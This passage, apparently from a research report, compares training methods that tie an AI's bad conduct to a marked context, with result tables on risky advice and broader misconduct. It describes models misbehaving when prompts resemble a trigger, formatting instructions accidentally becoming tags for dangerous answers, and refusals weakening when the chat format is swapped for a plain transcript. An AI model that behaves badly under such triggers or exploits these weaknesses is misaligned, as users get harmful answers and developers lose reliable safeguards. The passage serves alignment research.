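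The earlier experiment used this method, called Inoculation Midtraining. A 120-billion-parameter model was trained on documents about the token, then on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. In a typical document, an AI gives bad advice in the special context, and a researcher then notes that it would behave well anywhere else. The table also gives results for three test prompts that resemble the token's meaning but don't contain it.

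| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Same training prompts, but no documents about the token | 49% | 41% |
| Trained on the documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Same model, prompt mentions "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, prompt mentions "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Same model, prompt mentions "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Harmless features of the bad advice still carried over to ordinary prompts. Some versions of the data gave the advice in German, in verse or in capital letters, and the model often kept that style in other conversations.

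Putting the word "quarantine" in the prompt removed the whole benefit for risky advice, although none of the three prompts had caused risky advice before the model trained on such advice. This points to a basic difficulty with the method. A meaningless token didn't prevent misconduct, but the documents can only explain the token in ordinary words, which the model can also connect with the bad behaviour.

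The documents worked only partly because of what they said about misconduct. The researchers also tried documents about a context in which an AI relates everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaves just as well as usual. On average, these reduced risky advice by 9 points and broader misconduct by 13, compared with about 32 and 20 for the documents about misconduct. Much of the reduction in broader misconduct may therefore come from learning that behaviour can depend on context, whatever the behaviour is.

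More documents didn't always help. The model gave risky advice 38% of the time with 1.8 billion tokens of documents, compared with 26% in a repeat of the experiment with 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many examples of misconduct may eventually outweigh the statements that confine it to a special context. Results were unreliable in models of other sizes, possibly because the researchers had tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model. In the 550-billion-parameter model, the method reduced broader misconduct but had little effect on risky advice.

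Inoculation prompting needs far fewer resources than Inoculation Midtraining and generally did at least as well. It reduced risky advice further, had a similar effect on broader misconduct, and let harmless styles carry over at least as well. Inoculation Midtraining did better in one reinforcement-learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. When its documents covered several kinds of misconduct, the model behaved well without the token in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

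The advantage disappeared when training also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, such as a ban on exclamation marks. The model then misbehaved more often on questions that came with these instructions. Every dangerous answer in training had come after such instructions, so they had accidentally become a tag for dangerous answers.

### What the model does without the mark

| Method | What the developer marks | When | Behaviour without the mark |
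|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tokens | Every sentence, by quality | Pretraining | Uncertain, so the developer always supplies "good" |
| Warning tokens | Harmful passages | Pretraining, with some examples in post-training | Closer to the safer, unmarked text |
| Marked hazardous knowledge | Hazardous sentences and answers | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | Refuses most hazardous questions |
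| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | Reflections by the desired persona | Pretraining and every chat | Keeps most of its values but loses many refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | Examples of bad conduct | Post-training | Behaves better, unless the prompt resembles the instruction |
| Inoculation Midtraining | Descriptions and examples of bad conduct | Midtraining and post-training | Behaves better, unless the prompt resembles the token's meaning |

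For the Synthetic Persona Pretraining entry, Minder and colleagues replaced the usual chat format with a plain transcript. The model's choices in the dilemmas barely changed, but it became much easier to get harmful answers from it. Its refusals therefore depended more on the mark than its values did.

Marks for desired conduct have a practical advantage over marks for bad conduct. A developer controls the chat format and can add the same token to every reply, but can't stop users from writing something that resembles a mark for bad conduct. The desired persona still has to be strong enough to survive later training, and the developer has to pay for the text that teaches it.

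A web address would be a less precise mark than any of these, because one site contains many speakers. Putting the assistant token before text from a few admired sites also might not make the Assistant resemble their writers. The synthetic persona showed its values in the dilemmas only when post-training contained matching answers, and writers on even the best sites seldom answer requests the way an assistant has to.
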